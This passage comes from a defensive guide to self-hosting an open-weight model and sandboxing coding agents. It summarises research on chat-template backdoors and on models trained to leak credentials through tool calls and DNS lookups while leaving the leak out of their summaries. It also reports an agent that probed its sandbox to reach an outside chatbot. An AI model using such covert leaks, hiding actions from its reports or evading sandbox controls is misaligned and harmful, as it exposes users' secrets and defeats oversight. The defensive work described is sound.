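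Scans on the hosting site are a useful extra check. Hugging Face reads the instructions in each pickle without running them and lists the functions they import, but it says in its documentation that this check isn't foolproof. The site also runs every file through an antivirus program. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, a file with no badge may be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed, so a file without a warning hasn't necessarily passed.

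### Refuse bundled code unless someone has reviewed it

Developers sometimes release a model whose design is too new for existing inference servers, so they include Python files that run it. Transformers, Hugging Face's software library for running models, runs this code only if the user allows it through a setting called `trust_remote_code`. Guides often include instructions to turn this setting on, and the code then runs with the same access as the inference server, including to every prompt.

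It is usually better to wait until the inference server has built-in support for the model's design. The server's maintainers will have written or reviewed that code in public, and the company can delete the Python files from its copy of the model. If the company can't wait, a programmer should read every line of those files and look for anything that opens a network connection, starts another program or decodes hidden text. The programmer should also read the configuration file, which can direct the library to code in another repository.

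The fake Privacy Filter shows why comparing hashes is no substitute for reading the code. Its script began with a dummy model and invented training output to look like a normal loader. It then called a function whose name suggested an integrity check. The function turned off verification of secure connections, fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it. The attacker could change the command at any time without touching the repository, so the script's hash would have stayed the same. A reviewer can reject any script that downloads and runs other code, whatever it currently downloads.

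### Tampered chat templates

A chat template is a small program that comes with the model. For each request, it combines the system instructions, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies into one text, with markers that show who wrote what. The model receives only this text, so a tampered template can insert instructions that neither the user nor the company wrote.

*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, first released in February 2026 and since revised) showed that a tampered chat template can create a backdoor in many models. The researchers used GGUF, a format that packs a model, its tokenizer and its chat template into one file and is often chosen by people who compress models for smaller machines. They changed only the template, not the weights. With each tampered template, the model behaved normally until a trigger appeared, which in most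 tests was an ordinary phrase that a user might well type.

The team tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 factual questions under each of four conditions: with the original or the tampered template, and with or without the trigger. In other tests, the tampered template contained an instruction for the model to include a web address the researchers had chosen, or for an agent to carry out a task its user had not requested. The table compares the tampered template's effects with and without the trigger.

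| Test | No trigger | Trigger present |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions answered correctly, average of the 18 models | About 90% | 15% |
| Reply contains a visible web address | 0% | 90% |
| Reply contains an address hidden in its formatting | 0% | 81% |
| Reply contains an encoded address | 0% | 67% |
| Agent based on GPT-OSS-20B does the attacker's task | Under 1% | 69% |
| Agent based on Mistral-8B does the attacker's task | Under 1% | 61% |
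| Agent based on Qwen3-8B does the attacker's task | Under 1% | 19% |

The wrong answers were fluent and plausible. When asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, one model answered "medical doctor" instead of "priest". Larger models tended to follow the hidden instruction more completely. Accuracy fell to 19% for the smallest Llama model and 0.2% for the largest, with 70 billion parameters. The study did not test models as large as GLM-5.3, but its results give no reason to expect a more capable model to resist the instruction. Qwen3-8B's lower score came mostly from failures in which it concentrated on the user's task or ran out of tokens while still reasoning, not from refusals.

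The researchers repeated the tests of three models on four inference servers (llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang). Success rates differed by less than 5% on average because all four servers run the template before the model receives any input, so changing servers does not protect you.

In one demonstration, a shopping agent sent made-up card details to the researchers' server in all four trials that reached a shop's payment page, then completed the purchase as usual. It sent nothing in three trials that never reached the payment page. In another, a coding agent building a web application added a link to an outside script and didn't mention the link in its summary of the work.

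Software that scans users' messages or retrieved documents for malicious instructions did not help, because the template adds its text after the scan, in the place reserved for trusted instructions. In a second set of agent tests, one defence reduced the attack's success rate against Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but the agent then failed every legitimate task.

Fogel and colleagues uploaded several tampered models to Hugging Face and then removed them. The site's scans for known malware, unsafe pickle files and other dangerous code raised no warning. A chat template is plain text made of ordinary commands, so these scanners had nothing to match. Hugging Face had replied to the researchers' disclosure in June 2025 that the behaviour was not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models on personal computers, answered that users are responsible for reviewing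 what they download.

There is little sign so far that attackers use the method. In *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson surveyed the roughly 157,000 GGUF models listed on Hugging Face in January 2026. After removing duplicates, he had about 50 distinct templates worth reading, and he found no malicious ones. Templates that differed from the published version usually did so because of style or a different inference server. Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates on the site that April, so the two surveys evidently grouped templates differently. A tampered template could also have appeared since January. Hodgkinson's survey suggests the danger is rare, but checking a template is still worthwhile because it takes only a few minutes.

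Users can check the template by extracting it from the downloaded file and comparing it line by line with the one in the developer's repository. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that does this. Users need to examine the file itself because Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* warns that a repository page can display a clean template while the download contains a different one. Testing a few prompts is not enough, because the study's tampered templates produced exactly the same text as the originals until the trigger appeared.

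A difference isn't proof of an attack, because many organisations edit templates to add their own instructions. Fogel and colleagues expect that a hosting site comparing every template would raise too many false alarms, but a company with one or two models can have a programmer explain each changed line. It can also ignore the downloaded template and use the developer's own. The llama.cpp server, for example, can read a template from a separate file.

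### When the hash can't match

Suppose the payroll company wants to run GLM-5.3 on half a server. On Hugging Face, it finds a GGUF copy that a volunteer compressed to half a byte per weight. The original is 1,506 gigabytes and the copy is about 377. Their hashes can't match, because a hash depends on every byte in a file and compression rewrites nearly all of them.

Half a byte can represent 16 values. If a small group of weights ranges from −0.08 to 0.07, the compression program can space the 16 values 0.01 apart and round a weight of 0.0137 to 0.01. It rounds nearly all of the model's 753 billion weights this way. Even a copy with unchanged weights would have a different hash if it used a different file format. The volunteer may publish a hash of the compressed file, but the company can use it only to confirm that it received what the volunteer uploaded.

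Fogel and colleagues point out that developers usually release full-size weights and leave volunteers to make the compressed files that people run. GGUF files make up about 89.5% of the compressed models on Hugging Face.

If the developer publishes its own compressed version, the company should use that and check it in the usual way. Otherwise, the best choice is generally to download the original, check its hashes and compress it in-house with open-source software. This way, no outsider handles the model between the developer's release and the company's server. Compression needs at least 1.9 terabytes of disk space for both versions but can run without expensive graphics processors. The company could also skip compression and rent more hardware, since the uncompressed model needs about four times the memory.

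Checking the volunteer's copy takes more work than using it saves. The company can check it in two ways, both of which require downloading the original. It can repeat the compression with the same program, version and settings and see whether the hashes match, but then it has already made its own copy. Or it can compare each compressed weight with the original. In the example above, simple rounding moves a weight by no more than 0.005, so a larger change needs an explanation. But some compression methods deliberately make larger changes to preserve quality, and a skilled attacker might keep a harmful change within the normal range.

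A company might still accept the volunteer's copy for low-risk work, such as sorting public documents. It should then replace the tokenizer and chat template with the developer's versions and record that nobody has verified the weights.

### Keep an approved copy

Once the files pass these checks, the company should save them in internal storage that its inference servers can read but not change. Servers and employees should load models only from there. The company will then still have a working copy if the developer withdraws the model, and engineers won't download an unchecked one.

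Each copy needs a provenance record, a history of where the files came from and what happened to them. For the payroll company's compressed GLM-5.3, the record would include the repository's name, the commit hash, the original file hashes and the result of any signature check. It would also include the compression program's version and settings, the hashes of the new files, and the name of the person who approved them. If somebody later discovers a fault in one version of the compression program, the company can use these records to find which models it affects.

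The company can sign the approved folder with its own key, since the standard that Maruseac and colleagues describe works with private keys as well as public services. Each server can then verify the signature before loading the model, which would reveal whether someone inside the company had altered a file. If the network has no outside connection, staff should repeat the check after carrying the files in, to catch copying errors and tampering.

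These checks guard against impostors, careless volunteers and anyone who alters a model after its release. They can't detect anything planted before then, because a matching hash proves only that the file is the one the developer released. A dishonest developer could validly sign a model that contains a backdoor.

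## Cut the model's machines off from the outside

Even if a model's files pass every check, the server running it may still contact other companies every few minutes. Several popular inference servers send usage reports, fetch files or look for updates by default. A company that wants to keep its prompts in-house has to block this traffic and test that the block works. It also has to keep outsiders from connecting to the server, which thousands of operators have failed to do.

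### Traffic that an honest system sends

vLLM, a widely used open-source inference server, sends a usage report when it starts. The example in vLLM's *Usage Stats Collection* lists the cloud provider, the processors, the amount of memory, the model's architecture and the software version. It contains no prompts, and it goes to vLLM's maintainers, who have no connection with the model's developer. The vLLM source code shows that the server then sends a shorter message every 10 minutes for as long as it runs.

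Error reports can reveal more, because the error message that comes with a stack trace (a list of the functions a program was running when it failed) sometimes quotes the input that caused the failure. On an inference server, that input may be a prompt. Hugging Face's *text-generation-inference documentation*, which covers another inference server, describes an option to leave out stack traces.

Inference servers also download models. If an engineer starts vLLM with a model's name instead of the path to a local folder, vLLM looks for the model on Hugging Face and downloads any missing files, bypassing the company's approved copy. Ollama, a popular program for running models on personal computers, downloads its own updates on macOS and Windows, according to its documentation. Attackers can exploit an updater. NewMaxx (2026) reported in *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* that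 the Windows updater had serious flaws that were still unpatched in May.

Ollama can also send prompts out by design. Besides running local models, it offers larger ones that run on the company's cloud servers, and a program reaches both through the same address on the user's machine. As datawookie's *Ollama Cloud* (2026) shows, the only difference in the request is the model's name. A programmer who picks a name ending in "cloud" therefore sends the code to Ollama's servers, though Ollama says it does not store these prompts.

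Programs around the server can also send prompts outside. Raycast, a desktop assistant that can use a local model, keeps prompts on the user's machine with a few exceptions. According to Raycast's *Local Models*, some tools, such as image generation, run on the company's servers, and the optional Cloud Sync stores chat histories there. Many companies also forward their server logs to an outside monitoring service, which receives the prompts if the logs contain full requests.

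### Settings that turn the traffic off

| Server | Setting | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM | `VLLM_NO_USAGE_STATS=1` or `DO_NOT_TRACK=1` | Stops usage reports |
| vLLM | `HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1` | Stops downloads from Hugging Face |
| Ollama | `OLLAMA_NO_CLOUD=1` | Turns off cloud models and web search |
| Ollama | `OLLAMA_HOST` left at its default | Accepts connections only from the same machine |

These are environment variables, values that a program reads from the operating system when it starts. Engineers often copy them from examples that may be meant for a different purpose. The launch command in Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments* turns usage reports off but sets `HF_HUB_OFFLINE` to 0, which leaves downloads on. It also gives the server a Hugging Face access token, a secret that an offline server doesn't need.

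### Why a network block is stronger than a setting

A setting works only if the program receives and applies it. An engineer may set the variable in one terminal window and later restart the server from a script that doesn't include it. A new version may also send more data than the old one did. The example report on vLLM's usage page comes from version 0.4.0, and the current code also reports the values of some of the server's environment variables.

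A firewall that rejects every outgoing connection blocks whatever the program tries to send. It also stops traffic that no setting covers, such as an upload started by an intruder or by code hidden in a model's files. vLLM keeps running behind such a firewall because it ignores failed reports. The settings are still useful, because once they stop the routine traffic, any remaining attempt to connect is worth investigating.

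The firewall should run on separate equipment, since an intruder who controls the server can change the server's own rules. Ordinary software can also bypass those rules. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) warns that Docker, which many people use to install inference servers, routes traffic past ufw, a common Linux firewall. An administrator may block a port in ufw without realizing that Docker keeps it open.

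### Block everything, then allow what the server needs

The payroll company could put its inference server on a separate part of its network, behind a firewall that rejects all traffic in both directions except for a short list of connections the company allows.

**Requests.** Only one machine, the gateway, may send prompts to the inference server. The gateway checks each employee's login, passes the request on and returns the reply. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) recommends a similar setup, in which the model server accepts only local connections and remote users connect through a VPN or a proxy that requires a login.

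The gateway needs protecting too. LiteLLM is the most popular open-source gateway, and *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes a scan of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet. Nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login. The researchers also found a flaw in LiteLLM's code that let a logged-in attacker run code with full control of the machine. The payroll company should set its own key, keep the gateway off the public internet and block its outgoing connections as well.

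**Outgoing connections.** The inference server may answer the gateway but may not open a connection to any outside address. This rule has to cover both versions of internet addressing, IPv4 and IPv6, because a firewall that filters only one leaves the other open. It also has to cover the server's management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart the server remotely and often has its own network port.

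This rule does not stop data from leaving in a reply. An intruder who can send requests through the gateway can also receive the replies, so the login check matters as much as the outgoing block.

**Name lookups.** Before a program connects to a website by name, it looks up the site's numeric address on a name server. Companies often block outside connections but leave lookups open, and a lookup can carry data. For example, a malicious program can send out the password "tulip42" by looking up `tulip42.thief.example`. The company's name server has no record of that name, so it passes the request on, and the request ends up at the name server for `thief.example`, which the attacker runs. The attacker now has the password, even though the program never connected to anything outside.

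A domain name can have up to 253 characters, enough for about 100 bytes of encoded data. A password fits in one lookup, and a megabyte of source code would take around 10,000. The defence is a name server that answers only for names on an approved list, such as those of the gateway and the internal storage, and refuses all other queries without forwarding them. The inference server should be unable to reach any other name server.

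A separate machine downloads new software and models. Staff check them there, then copy them to the approved storage, which is the only place the inference server loads files from. Urgent security fixes need a faster version of this process, with a named person who can approve them within a day. The server also needs the correct time and somewhere to send its logs, and the company can provide both internally.

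### Full physical disconnection

A firewall protects the machines only while its rules are correct. An administrator may open a port to solve a problem and forget to close it. Physical disconnection avoids this risk, because a mistaken rule can't expose machines that have no cable or radio link to any network that reaches the outside.

| | Default-deny network | Physical disconnection |
|---|---|---|
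| Who can use the model | Employees at their normal desks | Only people at connected terminals inside |
| What a mistake in the firewall can do | Open a route out | Nothing |
| Security fixes | Within a day, through the checked route | When staff carry them in |
| Main remaining routes | Gateway, administrators, employees' computers | People, removable drives, equipment brought inside |

Removable drives can carry malware as well as updates. The computers at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant had no internet connection, but the Stuxnet worm probably reached them on USB drives. Some organisations therefore bring updates in through a data diode, a hardware link that can carry data in only one direction.

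The payroll company's 200 programmers need the internet for their other work, so physical disconnection would mean a second computer for each of them and a lot of copying between the two. Some would probably photograph screens or carry drives between machines, which would create new ways for data to leak. A default-deny network is the better choice for this company. Disconnection suits a small group working on material whose loss would be very hard to repair, such as weapon designs or the signing keys for a widely used product.

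### An acceptance test

Before the server handles real data, the company should check that the block works. The test below uses 1,000 prompts containing canaries, fake secrets that reveal a leak if they turn up elsewhere.

1. **Prepare the prompts.** They should resemble real work, such as payroll code, contracts and bug reports. Each contains its own fake password and a web address with a unique code, under a domain the company owns. If anyone looks up that address, the domain's name server records the request and the code identifies the prompt.
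2. **Start recording before the server starts.** The firewall records every attempted connection, allowed or blocked, and the internal name server records every lookup. Both must run on machines that the inference server can't alter.
3. **Check that the recording works.** The company starts vLLM with usage reports on and leaves it running for just over an hour. By the schedule in its source code, vLLM should try to send one report at the start and six more by the end of the hour. The records should show at least seven blocked attempts, probably as refused name lookups. If they show none, the equipment is missing traffic.
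4. **Run the prompts.** The company restarts vLLM with usage reports off and sends all 1,000 prompts through the gateway, using the same chat pages and coding tools as its employees. Recording continues for at least a day, to catch tasks that run once every 24 hours.
5. **Search for the canaries.** Staff look for them in every log and backup the company keeps, and watch for lookups of the web addresses.

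| Result | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The server makes no attempt to reach an outside address or look up an outside name, and no canary appears outside | Pass |
| The firewall blocks a routine attempt that staff can explain, such as an update check | Turn the function off and repeat |
| The firewall blocks an attempt that nobody can explain | Fail until someone finds the program responsible |
| A connection gets out, or a canary appears outside | Fail; disconnect the server and investigate |

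Staff should count every attempt, even if they find no canary in it, because a program can hide a canary by encrypting or compressing what it sends. A lookup of a canary address may also come from an employee's computer, for example when a chat page loads an image from a link in a reply. In that case the server did not make the lookup, but the chat page still needs fixing.

Passing the test does not rule out rare attempts. If each prompt independently had a chance *p* of causing an attempt, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 prompts would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, so the test can rule out higher rates with 95% confidence. At 10,000 prompts a day, a rate of 0.3% would still mean 30 attempts daily. The calculation also applies only to prompts like those in the test. A backdoor triggered by a particular customer's name would go undetected if that name never came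 up. The test also does not check whether the replies are correct or safe.

The company should therefore leave the recording on permanently. A single blocked attempt justifies an alarm on a server that has no reason to contact the outside. Alerting on every blocked attempt is much easier than picking out suspicious traffic on an office network, where thousands of connections a minute are normal.

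### Servers left open to the internet

Some self-hosted models are open to anyone who finds their address. In the most recent count, the security company Rapid7 scanned the internet on 10 November 2026 and found 7,675 open Ollama servers. According to Cornelißen, 4,209 of them, or 55%, had traces left by strangers in their lists of installed models. Germany had the most open servers, with 1,306, followed by China and the United States.

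The traces included models that intruders had apparently installed as markers, some with the server's address in the name. On 55 servers, the names contained encoded paths to files such as the one where Linux stores password hashes. These names show which files the intruders wanted, but not whether they got them. Some markers dated from June and were still there in November, so the owners had presumably not checked their list of models for five months.

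Other counts are much higher, mostly because they measure something else. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* recorded 175,108 different Ollama hosts over 293 days, but 36% appeared only once and about 23,000 produced most of the activity. Such a total can also count a home computer more than once if its internet address changes. Decoys set up by researchers inflate counts too. Censys' *Ollama Drama* excluded machines that looked like decoys and counted about 10,600 hosts in September 2025.

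*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports a broader count by researchers at Mysterium VPN, who found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of them with a login check. *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) reports the broadest count, by Censys, which found nearly 268,000 internet-facing systems running 44 AI products in July, up 63% in nine months. That total includes many tools that are not inference servers, and some of the systems may require a login.

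An open server usually results from one wrong setting. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from its own machine. It requires no password, so changing the listening address to `0.0.0.0` lets in anyone who can reach the machine. Ollama's example command for Docker also opens the port to other machines. Cornelißen recommends replacing `11434:11434` in that command with `127.0.0.1:11434:11434`, which limits the port to the local machine.

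Strangers find such servers within hours. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoys that imitated badly configured LiteLLM, vLLM and Ollama servers. The first malicious request arrived within five hours, and in four weeks the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. About three-quarters of the requests only checked what was on the server, for example by listing its models, and only about 6% of the addresses ever asked a model to generate anything.

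Some outsiders who find an open model server want free computing power. The security company Sysdig investigated an attacker who had connected a hacking tool to somebody else's open Ollama server without needing to exploit a software flaw. The damage is worse if the model can search company documents, because outsiders can then get the code that the company was keeping from the model's developer. SentinelLABS points out that an outsider could simply ask the model which API keys appear in the codebase.

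### Flaws in the inference servers

Attackers can also exploit programming errors. The table lists flaws from 2026 that they can exploit without logging in. All available severity scores for the four Ollama and llama.cpp flaws are above 9 out of 10.

| Software | Record | What an attacker could do | Affected versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | CVE-2026-7482 | Read the server's memory | Before 0.17.1 |
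| llama.cpp, RPC server | CVE-2026-34159 | Run any code | Before b8492 |
| llama.cpp, RPC server | CVE-2026-39909 | Run any code | Before b8585 |
| llama.cpp, main server | CVE-2026-43631 | Run any code, if the idle-sleep option is on | b7492 to b9060 |
| vLLM | CVE-2026-116177 | Use up the memory | 0.10.2 to 0.24.x |

The Ollama flaw is the most relevant to espionage. NVD's *CVE-2026-7482 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes how an attacker sends a model file whose header lists more data than the file contains. While compressing the model, Ollama reads past the end of the data and copies whatever is next in memory into the new file. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482* adds that the copied memory can include API keys and users' conversations, and that the attacker can then tell Ollama to upload the file to an outside server. Blocking outgoing connections would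 stop that upload, even if nobody had updated the server.

llama.cpp, the program that popularised the GGUF format, has a component called the RPC server that spreads a model over several machines. For CVE-2026-34159, NVD's *CVE-2026-34159 Detail* states that an attacker needs only a network connection to that component, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-34159* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, gives a severity of 9.8. Lutra Security's *llama.cpp Use-After-Free in RPC GRAPH_RECOMPUTE Handler* (2026) describes another flaw in the same component, published in August. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-43631* (2026) covers the main server, which an attacker can take over by sending requests just as it goes to sleep. A company that runs its model on one machine can leave the RPC server off, and anyone can do without the sleep option.

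The vLLM flaw is less serious for confidentiality. *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (Ferris, 2026) reports that an attacker can exhaust the server's memory through its support for Nemotron-VL, a model family from Nvidia. That can stop the service, but it doesn't give the attacker any data.

Outsiders can still reach a server that has no public address. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) describes an Nvidia tool that left Ollama open without a login on Windows computers. If the user visited a malicious page, it could reach Ollama through DNS rebinding, in which the page's web address first leads to the attacker's server and then switches to the local one, so the browser treats both as the same site. The page could then give the model lasting instructions, in effect sabotaging it without changing the weights. Internal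 servers therefore also need a login and security updates installed promptly.

### Prompts kept in logs

A company's own prompt logs can become its largest collection of secrets. An employee who isn't allowed to open the payroll database might be able to read a log containing pieces of it. The DeepSeek database that Wiz found open to the internet in January 2025 contained logs, and a company that hosts its own model can leave its logs exposed in the same way.

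Prompts often end up in logs because someone turned on logging to troubleshoot a problem. In its instructions for connecting one of its products to Ollama, Adobe warns that request logs can include prompts and advises turning them on only while troubleshooting. The gateway, the coding tools and the backup system may each keep their own copies too. The canary search at the end of the acceptance test will find many of these copies, because real passwords would be stored wherever a fake one turns up.

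For most purposes, the payroll company can log who used the model, when, which version answered and how many tokens the request took, and leave out the text. If it needs the text to investigate misuse or faulty code, it can encrypt those logs, limit access to a few named people and delete them automatically after, say, 30 days. Backups need the same deadline, or they will still contain the deleted prompts.

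## Limit what an agent can reach

An agent's commands usually run on a different machine from the model, so a firewall around the inference server does not restrict them. At the payroll company, the model might run on the isolated server while its commands run on a programmer's laptop, which has internet access, saved passwords and a full copy of the code. The company therefore needs to run those commands in a sandbox, which is a restricted environment.

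### How text becomes an action

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a failing overtime test. The agent software sends the model this request, a list of the available tools and the format for using them. The model replies with a tool request, a short piece of structured text such as:

`{"tool": "run_command", "command": "pytest tests/overtime"}`

So far the model has only produced text. The agent software recognises the format, extracts the command and passes it to the operating system to run. The software then adds the output, here a list of failed tests, to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The model may next request a file, then an edit, then another run of the tests. A long task can take hundreds of these rounds, and the programmer may read only the summary at the end.

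Each command runs with the permissions of the account that started the agent software, so coding agents usually start with access to all of their user's files, credentials and network connections. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) contrasts this with the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principle that a program should start with no access and receive only what its job requires.

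With this access, a model with planted behaviour can reach data and networks that a text-only model cannot. It can use one tool request to read a password file that the programmer never opened, and another to send the contents to an outside address. The same tools make sabotage easier, since the model can also delete a backup or change the script that builds the company's product.

### Controls that stopped or exposed leaks

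In three 2026 papers, researchers trained models to leak credentials or other private data through tools: *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei), *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues) and *Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski). Haryati and Zychlinski trained theirs to leak data from a sandbox that blocked almost all outbound traffic. These were laboratory demonstrations, not evidence that any developer has released such a model.

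The sandbox that Haryati and Zychlinski used could still look up the names of outside websites. When they restricted lookups to an approved list, the model still tried to leak the secret, but nothing left the network. Lookups of approved names kept working. The researchers say this defence is nearly free but almost never used. The payroll company already has such a list for its inference server and should apply one to the sandbox too.

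The name server also logged every refused lookup, so its log showed the attempt. Inside the sandbox, the command reported success even though the leak had failed, so a company relying on the agent's own records would have been misled. In this experiment, nobody had read the name server's log by the time the agent finished its task. An automatic alarm on refused lookups would alert someone to such attempts. The company should also limit who can read the log, since the refused lookups may contain the secret.

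Agents should not be able to change these logs. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, gives the example of an agent that installs security updates and can write to most of the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both, deleting the evidence.

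The company can also put canaries, the fake secrets from the acceptance test, in the sandbox and add an alarm for any attempt to log in with a fake credential, which no honest user has a reason to try. The alarm works however the credential left the sandbox, but only if the thief tries to use it.

Removing unnecessary tools helped too. The model trained by Haryati and Zychlinski never attempted the leak when it had no command line. An agent that summarises contracts needs to be able to read them, but a command line would add risk for no benefit.

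An agent can also get around network limits without any planted behaviour. Haryati and Zychlinski cite a September 2026 report by OpenAI about a research agent that had no malicious training. The agent tested its sandbox's network controls, found that name lookups still reached the outside, and used them to consult an external chatbot. OpenAI paused tool use for its most capable models while it fixed the problem by adding blocks at two independent layers and an approved list of names.

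### Check each action before it runs

An agent's summary is poor evidence of what it did. In the main test by Pallakonda and colleagues, none of the trained agents' replies mentioned the leak. The researchers therefore built a monitor that checks every tool request before the agent software runs it.

A small classifier reads each request in isolation and marks it as safe, suspicious or critical. In the recommended setup, a larger model called the judge then reads the conversation around each critical request and decides whether the user's task justifies it. The researchers tested several versions on 10,007 command-line requests.

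| Monitor | Leaks caught | Legitimate requests flagged | Average delay per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| With Qwen3.5-0.8B as judge | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |
| With Qwen3.5-2B as judge | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| With GPT-5-nano as judge | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |

GPT-5-nano raised the fewest false alarms, but it is a hosted model, so using it would send parts of the company's conversations to OpenAI. Qwen3.5-2B can run on the company's own machines. The smallest judge let through two leaks that the classifier had caught.

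Every malicious request in the test was the same command placed in a different conversation, so despite its perfect detection rates, the monitor might miss a leak that looked different. The false-alarm rates are better evidence because the legitimate requests included thousands of different commands.

Even a low false-alarm rate creates work. If each of the payroll company's 200 programmers has an agent that makes 100 requests a day, a 1.73% rate would produce about 346 false alarms a day. Reviewing them at 30 seconds each would take nearly three hours, which is manageable. But reviewers who see hundreds of harmless alerts may start dismissing them without reading them. The monitor is therefore best used in addition to limits that hold even when it misses something.

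### Choose what goes into the sandbox

The company needs to enforce its limits outside the model. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in tests. So telling the agent in the prompt not to use the internet is weak protection, even if nobody has tampered with the model. GLM-5.3 also completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage cyberattacks at least once, so the sandbox has to withstand a fairly skilled attempt to break out.

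*Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) describes a design in which the agent runs in a container or a small virtual machine. Both separate the agent's files and programs from the rest of the machine, but virtual machines do so more strongly because each has its own operating-system kernel, while containers share the host's. A firewall controls outbound traffic, and the agent gets a stand-in for the production code repository. A separate vault keeps the credentials hidden from the agent.

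#### Keep real credentials out

Programmers often store keys in environment variables or configuration files, where any command the agent runs can read them. For most coding work, the payroll company can replace the real keys with fake ones and connect the agent to a test database of invented employees, so that a leak of either would do little harm.

Some tasks need access to systems outside the sandbox. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends that a separate service issue a short-lived credential for each operation. A stricter version never gives the agent the credential. When the agent asks to save its changes, a small program outside the sandbox checks the request, adds the credential and passes the request on. The agent therefore can't leak the credential, but it can still misuse any action the program allows.

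#### Grant narrow permissions for a short time

An agent's permissions should match its task. In an example from *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding*, an agent fixing a failing test should not also be able to change the pipeline that builds and releases the software. Otherwise, a planted change could reach customers before anyone reviewed it.

Practitioners give similar advice about OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that can run commands on a user's machine. In *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026), limiting access was the most common defence, at 27% of suggestions. One practitioner recommended giving the agent its own GitHub token that can only create pull requests, which are proposed changes that a person can review before accepting. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that credentials expire when the job is complete, so that a stolen token can't be used after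 that.

#### Use read-only copies

An agent that needs to consult a contract or an old version of the code can work from a read-only copy. This protects the original from sabotage but does not prevent espionage, because an agent that can read a file can also try to send it out. The company should therefore copy in only the folders that the task requires, leaving out the customer list, for example, when the agent is working on overtime rules.

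The stand-in repository is useful for code that the agent has to edit. The agent can change the stand-in freely, and the real repository stays the same until a person accepts the changes.

#### Ask a person before anything goes outside

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends human approval for actions where a mistake would have serious consequences, including sending outbound network traffic and deleting important records. Operators should decide which actions need approval, because an agent that decided this could exempt itself.

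Approval requests have to be rare enough for people to read them. Pallakonda and colleagues describe how a user may check every request at first, then approve them automatically after the agent has produced enough good results. The payroll company could let the agent edit files and run tests freely inside the sandbox, but require approval before it sends anything outside. The reviewer should see the exact data and destination, since the agent's description of them may be wrong.

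#### Separate sensitive data from internet access

Zhang and Pei point out that self-hosted agents often combine stored user data with tools that can contact any outside address. Giving the data to one agent and the tools to another removes the most direct way for the data to leave. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes how OpenHands, an open-source coding system, gives its coding agent access to files and its browsing agent access to the network.

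The division fails if the agents can exchange messages freely, because the coding agent could put a secret in a question and the browsing agent could include it in a web search. A person could approve each question, or the company could keep a local copy of the documentation so that the coding agent rarely needs the web. The browsing agent should also start each task without memory of earlier private work.

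### What the limits cost

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such limits reduce an agent's usefulness. It tested 12 models, including GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, on 89 command-line tasks, with three attempts per task. In the strictest setting, the agents could reach only approved websites, could not change system files and had no administrator rights.

Seven tasks became impossible because they required something the rules blocked. On the other 82, the average success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Most of the extra failures happened because agents ran out of time, often while looking for a way around a blocked step. The open-weight models, including GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, accounted for most of the added timeouts. These models all ran on an agent program called Terminus-2, so either the models or the program could have caused the timeouts.

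Most of the losses came from 32 tasks whose standard solution no longer worked under the rules. Success fell from 70.3% to 54.5% on those tasks, but only from 73.8% to 71.8% on the other 50. A company can therefore find where an agent is likely to fail by having a programmer do a few typical tasks under the same restrictions. If the agent keeps failing because it can't install a library, the company can add that library to the sandbox beforehand.

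Davidovich and colleagues measured the downsides of these rules, but not how well they prevent leaks. Their list of approved sites had 205 domains, far too many for a company worried about espionage, because data could leave through any approved site that accepts uploads. The payroll company would do better with an internal server that supplies checked libraries and never forwards requests to the outside.

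Their method of checking the sandbox is worth copying. Before each run, automatic tests confirm that forbidden actions and common ways around the rules fail, and that permitted actions still work. If a required test fails, the software discards the sandbox and starts a new one.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A company that followed this advice strictly would keep agents away from its payroll code. If it uses them there anyway, it accepts more risk than the agencies recommend and has more reason to combine these limits.

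### How much a slow leak can carry

Some companies limit how fast data can leave a sandbox. The time a leak takes is the size of the data divided by the speed:

time in seconds = size in bytes ÷ bytes per second

| Data | Size | At 100 bytes a second | At 1 byte a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access key | 40 bytes | 0.4 seconds | 40 seconds |
| 5,000 payroll records of 200 bytes | 1 megabyte | 2.8 hours | 11.6 days |
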